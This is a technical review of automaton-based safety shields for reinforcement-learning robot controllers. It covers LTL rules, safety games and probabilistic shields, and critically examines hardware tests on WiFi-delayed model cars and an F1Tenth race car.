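# Hardware Demonstrations of Automaton-Based Shields and How Much They Establish

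## What an automaton-based shield is and what it guarantees

A shield is a program that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks each action the controller proposes against a safety rule, lets acceptable actions through unchanged, and blocks or replaces the rest. For an automaton-based shield, engineers compute the acceptable actions beforehand from a formal version of the rule and a finite model of how the robot and its surroundings can move.

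The controller can be almost anything, but it is usually a learned policy, which is a trained controller (often a neural network) that maps observations to actions and has no safety proof. A common way to train one is reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Designers can subtract reward for every crash, which makes crashes rarer. But Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review for the *Communications of the ACM*, that even a trained agent acting on its best knowledge may choose an unsafe action.

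Shields began in hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) attached a small, automatically generated component to designs too complex to verify as a whole. The component was meant to enforce a few critical properties, correcting the output only when necessary. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied shields to learned policies in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, and Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, credit them with the first such use. Most later shields have run only in simulation. The 2025 review describes the applications to robotics and autonomous driving as recent first steps.

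### The rule and its automaton

Engineers write the safety rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about sequences of events. LTL takes ordinary true-or-false statements and adds operators for time, such as $G$ for "at every step from now on" and $X$ for "at the next step". The running example of Alshiekh and colleagues is a hot-water tank. It holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Its inlet valve wears out if it switches too often, so every new setting has to last at least three seconds. The water limits are $G(\text{level} > 0)$ and $G(\text{level} < 100)$. The valve rule for closing is

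$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

In words, whenever the valve is open now and closed one second from now, it is also closed two and three seconds from now. A matching clause covers opening.

An LTL formula counts as a safety rule if every violation happens after finitely many events and nothing later can repair it. "Never overflow" is a safety rule, but "the drone eventually reaches the depot" is not, because the drone could still arrive no matter how long it has wandered.

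Standard algorithms translate a safety formula into a safety automaton, a finite-state machine that reads events one by one and enters a bad state when they break the rule. The automaton is useful when the rule depends on earlier events. Bloem and colleagues use the example of traffic lights at a crossing between a highway and a farm road. A truth table over the current lights is enough to check the rule "Never show green to both roads." The rule "Never switch green from one road to the other without an all-red phase in between" requires memory, because the same pair of lights may be allowed or forbidden depending on what came just before. Their automaton for the whole rule set has three good states (highway green, farm road green, both red) and one error state. For a rule without memory, the automaton needs only one good state and the error state, and the rule amounts to a fixed set of safe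 states.

Labelling converts sensor data, such as a camera image or a voltage, into facts that a safety automaton can read, such as "the level is above 99 litres". The tank needs only three water labels: below 1 litre, between 1 and 99, and above 99.

### The abstraction

An automaton can recognise a violation but cannot anticipate one, because it contains no information about what might happen next. The abstraction supplies that information. It is a finite model, often a grid, that represents the robot's continuous position, speed and surroundings. For the tank, it records that an open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres a second and that the outflow is between 0 and 1 litres a second. It leaves out the heater's energy use, which matters a great deal to the learned policy but does not affect overflow.

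The abstraction can be crude, but it must allow everything the real system can do, because a missing behavior can make the shield incorrect. Extra behaviors only make the shield stricter than necessary.

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) states the condition precisely for a robot with continuous motion. The tool divides the state space into rectangular cells. In the ideal version of the method, an arrow for action $a$ runs from cell $C$ to cell $C'$ exactly when $a$ can lead from at least one point of $C$ to at least one point of $C'$, however unlikely that move is.

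Given all these arrows, a theorem extends the shield's guarantee from the grid to the continuous model. If the shield finds the cell that contains the current state and allows only the actions permitted in that cell, no run ever leaves the safe set. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, had already shown how a physical system and its abstraction must be related for a controller that receives only such rounded-off states to provably enforce its specification.

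For general nonlinear systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps, it is undecidable which cells can reach which. Uppaal Coshy therefore simulates the system from a lattice of sample points in each cell and keeps the arrows between cells that it finds, so it may miss corner cases. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) used the same approach earlier in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*. They concede that "hard safety guarantees are out of reach" and offer statistical evidence instead. A shield produced by a formal-looking method can therefore lack a proof, even for its own model.

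### The safety game, worked by hand

The product is a single graph that pairs every state of the safety automaton with every state of the abstraction, so it tracks both the history relevant to the rule and the system's current condition. The tank's product has 602 states after Alshiekh and colleagues merge the equivalent end states.

Two players then play a safety game on this graph. The environment player picks what happens next from everything the abstraction allows, and the robot player picks actions. The robot loses as soon as play enters a bad state and wins if that never happens. Modelling water or wind as an opponent is a way to cover all of these possibilities at once.

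The winning region is the set of states from which the robot can avoid bad states for ever, whatever the environment does. To find it, one works backwards from disaster. Start with the set $D_0$ of unsafe states. Add every state from which, whatever the robot does, the environment has a reply that lands in the set:

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every action } a \text{, some reply to } a \text{ leads from } s \text{ into } D_k \,\}$$

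The procedure repeats until nothing changes. The states left outside are the winning region. The graph is finite, so the procedure must stop, and its running time grows linearly with the size of the graph.

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone in a windy city. A simplified version uses a grid with columns 1 to 5 from west to east and rows A to D from south to north. Buildings fill cells 5A, 5B and 5C. Row D is open sky, and a drone that reaches it has cleared the buildings. The drone can fly north (N) or east (E), and the wind blows from the southwest. Flying north therefore moves the drone one cell north or northeast, and flying east moves it one cell east or northeast.

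The unsafe cells are 5A, 5B and 5C. In the first round, we check column 4. From 4A, flying north or east can end in 5B, so the wind can cause a crash either way and we add 4A to the set. From 4B, both actions can end in 5C, so we add 4B too. We don't add 4C, because flying north from there ends in 4D or 5D, and neither is in the set.

The second round adds 3A to the set. No single move from 3A can hit a building, but flying north may end in 4B and flying east may end in 4A or 4B, and the first round put both of those cells in the set. Cell 3B stays out because flying north from it ends in 3C or 4C. The third round checks 2A, which also stays out because flying north from it ends in 2B or 3B, and neither is in the set. This round adds no cells, so the calculation ends.

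The shield is what remains when one writes down, for each cell of the winning region, the actions whose every possible outcome stays inside the region:

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | N, E | N, E | N, E | N | building |
| B | N, E | N, E | N | dangerous (round 1) | building |
| A | N, E | N | dangerous (round 2) | dangerous (round 1) | building |

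The shield forbids flying east in 2A, three columns away from the wall, because the drone could end up in 3A, and from then on its safety would depend on the wind. The tank's shield also accounts for what could happen later. It forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, a number that isn't in the rule. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in and none can flow out, so opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 100.

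The winning region depends on which actions the model contains. If the drone could also hover, holding its position in any wind, every free cell would belong to the winning region, because the drone could hover there forever. The shield would then need to look only one step ahead. Many robots have a similar action because they can stop. This makes the game easy, but the safety argument then depends entirely on the assumption that stopping works.

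### Offering a list or overwriting an action

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to connect the finished table to a policy. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, comes before the policy and gives it the list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, comes after the policy and replaces its choice when that choice is unsafe. In cell 2A, the pre-shield's list contains only north. If the policy proposes east there, the post-shield replaces it with north. An intervention is any occasion when a shield blocks or replaces a proposed action, and the fallback action is the one the robot carries out instead.

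The list suits training if the learning algorithm can accept a mask of forbidden actions. Overwriting works with any controller, including an existing one that wasn't designed to work with a shield. But a policy trained behind an overwriting shield may never stop proposing unsafe actions, because the shield prevents their consequences, so the shield has to stay on after training ends.

In both forms, the shield interferes as little as its model permits. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield removes an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, taking that action would create a chance of a violation that no later choice could rule out.

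### Absolute and probabilistic guarantees

The drone's table gives an absolute guarantee. It treats a gust that comes once a year exactly like one that comes every minute, and in many settings this leaves the robot with hardly any permitted actions. The alternative is to put probabilities on the arrows and tolerate a small risk. An action is then allowed if, after taking it, the least probability of reaching a bad state within $h$ steps is at most $\varepsilon$. "Least" means that the calculation assumes the safest possible behaviour from the next step on. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, whose software library computes such shields, write the risk of action $a$ in state $s$ in essentially this form:

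$$\text{risk}_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; V_{h-1}(s')$$

Here $V_{h-1}(s')$ is the least probability, over all ways of acting, of reaching a bad state from $s'$ within $h-1$ steps.

Suppose the wind on the drone grid diverts each move with probability 0.05 and the horizon is three steps or more. From 4B, the safest plan is to fly north, which hits 5C with probability 0.05. From 3A, flying north ends in a crash only if the wind diverts the drone twice in a row, a risk of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, while flying east carries a risk of about 0.095. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the shield lets the drone enter 3A and fly north from it, which the absolute shield would never allow. There is still no acceptable action in 4B.

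However, $\varepsilon$ limits the risk of each decision, not the risk of the whole run. In an example from the 2025 review, a robot passes through four states in a row, and in each it can take a harmless action or one that fails with probability 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shield permits the risky action every time, because the robot could choose the harmless action in every later state. A policy that takes the risky action all four times fails with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%.

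*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every risk threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states in which no shield is both safe and maximally permissive. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the rule tolerates a 50% chance of death. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one room obeys the rule, but one that chooses it in both makes death certain. A shield observing the robot in the first room has no information about what the policy would have done in the second, so it must either block a policy that obeys the rule or let through one that breaks it. At a threshold of zero, the classical absolute shield is both safe and maximally permissive.

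### From the model to the robot

The absolute guarantee is that no violation occurs in the model. If play starts inside the winning region and every action passes through the shield, no sequence of events that the abstraction allows can break the rule, whatever the learned policy proposes.

Alshiekh and colleagues design the game so that if the world does something the abstraction rules out, such as the tank losing five litres in one second, play moves to what they call a paradise state, where the robot player has won regardless of what follows. This convention is sensible, since nobody can plan for events outside the model. It also determines the form of their proof, which shows that the rule's error state can occur only after the abstraction's error state, and so guarantees nothing once the world has departed from the model.

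For the guarantee to reach a physical robot, then, six links have to hold:

1. **The rule is correct.** It has to describe the harm that people want to avoid. In a pedestrian scenario of Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, a state counts as unsafe only if the car is moving faster than 2 metres per second close to the pedestrian. A slower bump would not violate the rule.
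2. **The labelling is correct.** A shield can keep the robot out of every state marked "collision", but as Könighofer and colleagues note, it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.
3. **The state estimate is accurate.** If the drone is in 3B and its navigation reports 2B, the shield consults the wrong entry and permits flying east, straight towards 4B. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, start from this gap: an ordinary shield assigns actions to the true state, whereas a robot with learned perception has only an estimate, with error rates that its designers know from limited data.
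4. **The abstraction covers the real motion.** A gust that carries the drone two cells voids the table. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remark that shielding techniques typically assume known safety-relevant dynamics, a requirement "seldom met in practice". Padding helps. Cano Córdoba and colleagues deliberately overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power.
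5. **Execution is timely.** The game assumes that the shield sees the present state and that its answer takes effect at once. With a delay of a few steps, the shield knows only where the robot was, plus the actions already under way. Designers can build a worst-case delay into the game, at a price: for the pedestrian scenario, the computation grew from 0.8 seconds without delay to 119 seconds with a delay of three half-second steps.
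6. **The fallback action works.** Brakes have to brake. There must also be a plan for states outside the winning region, where by definition no safe choice exists. Pranger and Könighofer's software picks the least risky action there, which is reasonable and guarantees nothing. Such states do turn up: rounding errors in the grid occasionally left the shield of Cano Córdoba and colleagues without a single permitted action in simulation, though no violation followed.

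No theorem about the game establishes any of these links, because they are facts about a particular machine in a particular place. Hardware experiments therefore provide information that the proof and the simulator cannot.

### Four tests for a hardware demonstration

Researchers call many kinds of safety filter "shields", including some that use no automaton or game. An experiment is relevant to the construction described here if it meets four criteria.

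The first condition is that the rule is a safety automaton or an equivalent finite safe set. Including safe sets admits rules without memory, such as "never touch the wall", whose automaton would have a single good state.

Engineers must also compute the shield from a model. Hand-written stop conditions don't meet this requirement, and neither do filters that estimate danger directly from experience, such as the model-free mode of *RECREG* (2026), a framework for unknown dynamics. The dynamic shields of Waga and colleagues are a borderline case. They solve a safety game, but on a model inferred from the agent's past runs, so they reduce accidents during training but don't rule them out.

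The shield must also act on an unverified controller. Engineers can use the same game to generate a complete controller that is correct by construction, and robots have run such controllers. Such an experiment tests the abstraction, but it gives no evidence about what happens when an untrustworthy policy repeatedly tries to exceed the limits.

Finally, the shielded system must have run on a physical machine. A toy-sized car on a laboratory floor qualifies, but a detailed driving simulator does not, because its cars move according to equations someone wrote.

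## A model car following another over WiFi

In *Safe Networked Robotics With Probabilistic Verification*, Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali (2023) built a shield for remotely controlled robots, which always act on old information, and tested it with two one-tenth-scale research cars. The leading car drives unpredictably. The following car carries a laser rangefinder and sends each scan over a congested WiFi link to a remote server, which works out the distance to the leader, chooses a speed and sends it back. The shield runs on the following car, where it uses the command's timestamp to determine how old the underlying scan is, then lets the command through or replaces it.

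The rule is $G\,\neg\,\text{unsafe}$, which means the follower must never be in an unsafe state, defined as closer than 0.2 metres to the leader. Checking the rule requires no memory, so all of the difficulty is in the abstraction. The rule depends on the present distance, but the follower has only a past one.

On the real car, the server runs a time-optimal controller, which tries to catch up with the leader as quickly as possible. Although this controller isn't learned, it is unverified, and it is dangerous here because it treats each delayed distance as the current one. Narasimhan and colleagues used trained controllers only in simulation.

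### The model before any delay

The starting point is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. Its states are bins of distance between the cars, and its actions are bins of speed for the follower. The probabilities come from an assumed range of speeds for the leader.

The model leaves out braking. Its state contains only a distance, so a new speed takes effect at once, and a follower told to stop has stopped by the next step. That may be close enough for a light car at low speed, but a model of a full-sized car would need to include the car's speed in its state.

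The assumed range of leader speeds also matters, because if it excludes reversing, stopping is always safe in the model, as hovering was for the drone. Narasimhan and colleagues don't give the range they used, or the number or width of the distance bins on the real car.

### Adding the delay

The delayed-communication model extends the state to all the information available to the follower, namely the last known distance, the speeds it has driven since then, and the current delay in time steps. The delay covers the whole round trip, including the server's computing time.

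In an invented example, each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and at step 10 the newest available distance is 1 metre, measured at step 8. The follower has since driven one step at 1 metre per second and one at 1.5, so the state is (1 m; 1, 1.5; delay 2). In those two steps the follower has moved 0.25 metres. The leader, whose speed can be anything from 0 to 2 metres per second, has moved between 0 and 0.4 metres. The true gap is therefore between 0.75 and 1.15 metres.

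The follower then drives one more step, at 0.5 metres per second. By step 11, one of three things has happened:

1. No command has arrived. The last known distance stays the same, the new speed joins the list and the delay rises by one. The state becomes (1 m; 1, 1.5, 0.5; delay 3).
2. A command has arrived with the current timestamp. The state becomes (distance at step 11; empty list; delay 0).
3. A command has arrived with an older timestamp, say from step 10. The distance at step 10 replaces the one from step 8, and the two speeds driven before step 10 drop off the list. The state becomes (distance at step 10; 0.5; delay 1).

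The delay can therefore fall by any amount but can rise by only one step at a time. In the first case, the probability of the new state is just the probability that the delay rises. In the other two cases it is a product:

$$P_\tau(\tau' \mid \tau)\;\times\;P(d' \mid d,\ \text{the first } \tau-\tau'+1 \text{ speeds on the list})$$

Here $\tau$ and $\tau'$ are the old and new delays, $d$ and $d'$ are the old and new known distances, and the list includes the speed just driven. In the third case above, $\tau - \tau' + 1 = 2$, which is the number of speeds that dropped off the list.

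This construction can miss violations that happen during a delay. The second factor adds up every route from $d$ to $d'$, including routes that pass through an unsafe distance, but the model registers a violation only when a distance that reaches the state is unsafe. If the cars come within 0.2 metres of each other during a delay and move apart again before the next known distance, the model counts the run as safe. One could fix this by making it impossible to leave an unsafe state in the basic model, but Narasimhan and colleagues don't mention doing so. On the real car, the longest modelled delay is two steps, so at most two distances in a row can go unchecked.

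Narasimhan and colleagues also describe a simpler version for when engineers know only the maximum delay. It always uses the observation from that many steps ago, even if a newer one is available. Every distance then eventually appears in the model, but the shield treats every delay as the maximum.

### How fast the model grows

Suppose there are 20 distance bins, 5 speeds and a maximum delay of 3 steps. The list of past speeds has three slots, and each slot has 6 possible values: one of the 5 speeds or a blank. The delay can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. That gives at most 20 × 6³ × 4 = 17,280 states.

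Most of these combinations can't occur, because the delay determines how many slots are full. With a delay of 1, for example, the list holds exactly one speed. Counting only the consistent combinations gives 20 × (1 + 5 + 25 + 125) = 3,120 states. The state counts Narasimhan and colleagues report for their simulations follow this formula.

| Maximum delay (steps) | Upper limit on states | States that can occur |
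|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 240 | 120 |
| 2 | 2,160 | 620 |
| 3 | 17,280 | 3,120 |
| 4 | 129,600 | 15,620 |
| 5 | 933,120 | 78,120 |

Each extra step of delay multiplies the number of possible states by about five, and the computing time can grow with the square of the number of states. For the simulated tasks with a maximum delay of three steps, the main calculation took close to an hour, and the finished shield took up less than 50 megabytes. An hour is acceptable because engineers do this work before the car drives. But a more detailed description of the surroundings would multiply the number of states before delay is counted, and the delay would then multiply that larger number.

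### Building the shield to a chosen probability

This shield is probabilistic. Its threshold $\varepsilon$ is a minimum probability of staying safe rather than a maximum risk, so a higher value makes the shield stricter. The shield permits speed $a$ in state $x$ if $Q(x,a) \geq \varepsilon$, where $Q(x,a)$ is the highest achievable probability of never becoming unsafe after that choice. If no speed meets the threshold, the shield permits only the safest one.

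A threshold on each decision doesn't limit the risk of a whole run, as the example of the robot passing through four risky states showed. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledged this in an earlier version of the paper, *Safe Networked Robotics via Formal Verification* (2023), which gave no guarantee for a whole run. The published version adds a search that provides one. The user chooses a target safety probability $\delta$ for the whole run. The algorithm starts from $\varepsilon = 0$, which permits everything, and calculates the probability that this particular controller stays safe with the resulting shield. It then raises $\varepsilon$ in small steps until that probability reaches $\delta$. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the search always succeeds if $\delta$ is no higher than the best safety probability any controller could achieve from the same starting states.

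Suppose the four-state robot has a controller that always takes the risky action, and the survival target is $\delta = 0.9$. For every $\varepsilon$ up to 0.9, the shield permits the risky action in all four states, and the robot survives with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. For any $\varepsilon$ above 0.9, the shield forbids the action in all four states, so survival is certain, which exceeds the target but loses all the efficiency the risky action would have gained. Because the same threshold applies in every state, the shield can't permit the risky action once and forbid it afterwards.

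The search needs the controller as a table that maps states to actions. No such table exists for a human driver, so the algorithm instead calculates the safety probability for the worst driving the shield allows. The guarantee then covers any driver, but the shield may have to be stricter.

Requiring certainty would be even more restrictive. Narasimhan (2024), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, explains that certainty requires planning for the longest delay at every step, even though that delay is very rare.

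### The simulations

Narasimhan and colleagues measured this drawback in two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid from one corner to the opposite corner while an obstacle wanders. The robot wins by reaching the goal, loses by colliding, and draws if 50 steps pass without either. In the second, a car follows a leader for 100 seconds and must stay at least 5 metres behind. Both controllers were trained by reinforcement learning.

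Longer delays made the shielded robots more cautious. As the maximum delay rose from zero to three steps, the robot could stay safe with a probability above 0.95 from fewer starting positions. On the grid, wins turned into draws, and in the car task the follower kept a larger distance. Raising $\delta$ had a similar effect, as the grid robot both lost and won less often. Without a shield, the robots broke the safety rule.

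Using the delay statistics recovered some of the lost efficiency. With a maximum delay of three steps, the shield that used them led to more wins and closer following than the one that always assumed the maximum. The size of that advantage depends on the network. The delay in these simulations was mostly zero, which is when always planning for three steps wastes the most. The two shields would behave much more alike on a link that is always slow.

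The car task also favoured the follower. The leader could change its speed by at most 0.2 metres per second each second and the follower by 0.5, so the follower could brake two and a half times as hard. The simulation did not include the harder case of a leader that brakes as sharply as the follower can.

### The real cars

For the hardware test, Narasimhan and colleagues recorded WiFi delays over several runs and sorted them into three 100-millisecond bins, for delays of 0, 1 or 2 steps. From the recordings they estimated the probability of each delay following another. Narasimhan identifies the network as the university's public WiFi, so real traffic caused the delays.

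The experiment tested the same controller with no shield, with a shield that always assumed the maximum delay, and with a shield that used the delay statistics. Without a shield, the follower came closer to the lead car than the 0.2-metre limit. With either shield, it stayed outside that limit in the recorded trajectories.

The follower also kept a greater distance when the network delay was longer. During the first ten seconds, while the delay was under 100 milliseconds, the average distance was below 1.25 metres. When the delay reached about 200 milliseconds, the follower began keeping about 1.5 metres away. This is good evidence that the shield responded to the delay as designed, which couldn't be inferred from the number of violations alone. The interventions happened when the follower was close to the leader, and the shield that assumed the maximum delay never intervened beyond about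 2.25 metres.

The shield with delay statistics let the follower drive closer than the other shield, and Narasimhan and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001). They don't state what counted as one observation. If it was one distance reading, many readings came from the same drive and depend on each other, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Both shields kept the rule, and the test compares only their efficiency, meaning how closely they let the car follow.

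The safety evidence is harder to weigh because the published paper does not report the number of drives, the total driving time or the number of interventions, although a plot marks when interventions occurred. Without those figures, "no violations" cannot be turned into a rate. The hardware shield used a fixed $\varepsilon$ of 0.95, and the paper gives no target $\delta$ for it. The paper's main theoretical advance over earlier probabilistic shields is its theorem about whole runs, but the car experiment did not test a stated probability from that theorem.

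According to the appendix of the earlier version, the server received 1,080 range readings per scan and took those along the follower's direction of motion as the distance to the leader. Narasimhan and colleagues describe no second instrument, such as an overhead camera, to check this distance. If the rangefinder missed the leader, perhaps because the leader had moved off to one side in a bend, the shield would act on a wrong distance, and the same wrong distance could end up in the record. A violation might then go undetected unless it led to a crash.

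The shield surely works better than no protection, but a controller that ignores delay is easy to improve on, so two further comparisons would have helped. Running the controller on the car itself, with almost no delay, would have shown how many of the unshielded violations were due to the network and how many to the controller's aggressive driving. Testing a simple hand-written rule, such as stopping whenever the last known distance is under a metre, would have shown how much the formal model contributes.

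The earlier version used more varied drivers. Five people each steered the follower with a game controller while watching delayed and often jittery video from the car. Narasimhan and colleagues report that the shield prevented collisions and that the distance between the cars grew with the delay. Five trials is a small sample, and avoiding a collision is a weaker result than staying 0.2 metres away. Still, the trials show the same shield working with drivers whose behaviour nobody could specify in advance, which is the situation shields are meant for.

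The experiment with real cars tested delay on a live network with one moving obstacle, but the leader's range of speeds was an assumption. Narasimhan and colleagues call the leader unpredictable but don't describe how it drove, so readers can't tell whether its speed ever approached or exceeded the limits of that range.

### When the network is slower than the model

The model also assumes that the delay never exceeds a set maximum. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because it means that after two steps without a new command, the real car always receives one at the next step. The model doesn't cover a dropout lasting a full second, and Narasimhan and colleagues describe no separate rule for it. An obvious addition would be to stop the car after a set time without a command.

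Some other networks exceed the 300-millisecond limit of the WiFi car's three delay bins. In remote-driving experiments over 4G, *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) measured delays of about 100 milliseconds from the operator to the vehicle and 300 milliseconds back, or 400 for the round trip. For such a network, engineers would have to record its delays and compute a new shield with a maximum delay of at least four steps. An error in that maximum could have serious consequences, because control can deteriorate suddenly. In 180 simulated runs, *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) found that a lane-keeping controller was robust below a one-way video delay of 150 milliseconds and failed rapidly above 225, a difference smaller than one of the WiFi car's delay bins.

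Nobody appears to have repeated the car experiment on a different network, but work from 2025 and 2026 addresses some of its assumptions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute shields for models whose exact probabilities are unknown but lie within a known set, and guarantee safety for the worst probabilities in that set. This would suit the WiFi car, where both the leader's behaviour and the delay statistics are estimates, but it would not help with a delay that the model leaves out.

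*Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (Akbarzadeh, Mamduhi and Lavaei, 2025) presents a remote controller that keeps a system safe with a calculated probability despite a constant delay and random message loss, and demonstrates it on an electrical circuit. The method needs no grid because it uses a barrier certificate, a function whose values separate the starting states from the unsafe ones. *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (Akbarzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a class of nonlinear systems and adds a buffer at the machine. Each message contains several planned commands, which the machine works through when new messages fail to arrive. If the commands run out, the machine keeps repeating the last one.

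In both cases the safe controller does all the controlling, so there is no untrusted controller for it to restrain. Both also assume that each message is lost at random, independently of the others. In the WiFi car's model, the next delay depends on the current one, which is more realistic because congestion on a real network tends to last.

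## A model race car learning to drive on a real track

The controller on the WiFi car ignored delay but already knew how to drive, whereas a policy at the start of reinforcement learning acts more or less randomly. Engineers normally let such a policy crash in a simulator until it improves. In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2023) trained one from scratch on a physical car, with a shield, which they call a supervisor, that kept the car from hitting the walls.

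The car is an F1Tenth, a one-tenth-scale racing car that many laboratories use as a test platform. Its policy is a small neural network. Ten times a second, it receives 20 distance readings from a laser rangefinder and returns a steering angle of up to 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) to either side. The speed is constant, so the policy controls only the steering. The shield instead needs the car's position and heading on a map of the track, which the car estimates from its laser scans.

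The rule is to stay on the track, and it needs no memory. Evans and colleagues start directly from the set of positions inside the track boundaries, without writing the rule in temporal logic.

### Computing the safe set

The abstraction divides the map into cells 2.5 centimetres wide, or 40 per metre in each direction, and the car's heading into 41 segments of just under 9 degrees. One square metre of track therefore contributes 40 × 40 × 41 = 65,600 states. The abstraction also divides the steering range into 9 angles.

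The calculation starts with the set $K_0$ of all states on the track and shrinks it round by round:

$$K_{i+1} = \{\, x \in K_i : F(x) \cap K_i \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

Here $F(x)$ is the set of states the car can reach from $x$ in one time step, one for each steering angle. Each round keeps a state only if at least one steering angle leads from it to a state kept in the previous round. When a round removes no states, the remaining states form the safe set.

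An invented example shows why one round isn't enough. Suppose a car moves 0.4 metres per step and its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres. If it starts out pointing straight at a long wall and turns as tightly as it can, it still gets 0.38 metres closer after one step, 0.67 after two and 0.80 after three, when it is almost parallel to the wall. The first round therefore removes the head-on states within 0.38 metres of the wall, the second extends that distance to 0.67 metres, and the third extends it to 0.80. Later rounds change almost nothing.

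The looking ahead matters because this car can't stop. Unlike a drone that can hover, it must always have somewhere to go.

*Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (Evans, 2023), the dissertation that includes this work, gives results for several simulated tracks. At 2 metres per second, the calculation took 31 to 35 rounds. On maps of the Spanish and Monaco circuits, about half of the states remained, compared with 72% on a widened version of the Austrian circuit.

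### A game with one player

The model predicts exactly one outcome for each steering angle, whereas an action in the safety game can have several. The algorithm checks whether some sequence of steering angles keeps the car on the track if the car moves as predicted. Its safe set is the winning region of a game in which the second player never moves, and its guarantee doesn't cover a slippery patch or a worn tyre.

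The guarantee has another gap, because the algorithm ensures safety only for a car exactly on a grid point, and a real car almost never is. The algorithm is a standard one, which Evans credits to the mathematician Saint-Pierre. Liniger and Lygeros (2017) applied it to model race cars in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* and pointed out this gap. They offer a two-player version that treats the error from rounding to the grid as the opponent. Evans and colleagues used the one-player version, and Evans lists the unmodelled grid error among the limitations of the work.

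Liniger and Lygeros also tried both versions on real 1:43 scale cars. Their safe sets guided a route planner, so the experiment tested the abstraction but not a shield. They counted a violation for each control step in which the car was less than half a centimetre from the track boundary. In 200 seconds of simulated driving, the one-player version had no violations and the two-player version had one. In 200 seconds on the real track, they had 42 and 46. If the control steps lasted 20 milliseconds, as in the simulation, the car spent under a second in violation with each version. Liniger and Lygeros mainly blame the mismatch between the model and the real car. The opponent in the two-player version could only shift the car by a rounding error, so that version gave no protection against tyres that behaved differently from the equations.

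Evans and colleagues drove far less aggressively, and Evans describes two precautions. The model predicts 0.2 seconds ahead, twice the interval between steering commands, which makes the shield intervene earlier. The calculation also moves each track boundary inwards by 20 centimetres to allow for the size of the car. Other researchers give the width of their F1Tenth car as 31 centimetres. When a car that wide drives parallel to a wall, half its width would take up 15.5 centimetres of the margin, leaving about 4.5 centimetres to spare.

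### The check and the fallback action

Every time the policy proposes a steering angle, the shield does three things:

1. It uses a model of the car to predict the next position and heading.
2. It looks up whether that state belongs to the safe set.
3. If it does, the proposed angle goes to the wheels. Otherwise, a path-following program takes over for that step and steers towards a point on the centre line of the track.

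The safe set guarantees that some steering angle keeps the car inside it. However, the path follower computes its angle without using the set, so the construction doesn't ensure that this angle is safe. Evans and colleagues argue that the path follower always moves the car towards the middle of the track, away from the boundaries, but they don't prove it. Their claim is plausible in most places, but before a hairpin bend the straight line from the car to a point further along the centre line might cross the inner boundary.

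Evans tested the combination in simulation with a driver that steered at random for 50 laps. At a constant 2 metres per second, the shield intervened in 14% to 20% of steps, depending on the track, and the car never crashed. The path follower must have taken over thousands of times, so it clearly works well on these tracks. But the test counted only crashes, and a car can leave the safe set without crashing. If it does, the shield rejects proposals until one leads back in, and the path follower drives in the meantime. Safety at the edge of the set therefore depends on how well the path follower drives. A stricter design would have looked up which of the nine steering angles were safe and used the one nearest to the path follower's choice.

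Another problem was that the real car doesn't report its current steering angle. The wheels take time to turn, so a position can be safe if they already point left and unsafe if they point right. For the physical tests, Evans kept only the positions and headings that were safe for every possible steering angle. This is a sound way to handle missing information, but it made the shield much stricter. On the widened Austrian track, the share of states counted as safe fell from 72% to 57%, and the shield intervened against the random driver on 42% of steps, up from 13%.

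An error in the estimated position is more dangerous because it makes the shield look up the wrong state. Evans added random errors to the simulated position and found that the shield still prevented crashes with standard deviations up to 0.4 metres. However, the test was easier than real driving because it used the widened track and drew a new error at every update. Errors in opposite directions therefore largely cancelled out, whereas a real positioning system can be wrong in the same direction for several seconds.

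### Learning from interventions

Evans and colleagues subtract one point of reward each time the shield intervenes, to keep the policy from relying on it. The policy gets no other reward, not even for making progress, but the car makes progress anyway because its speed is constant.

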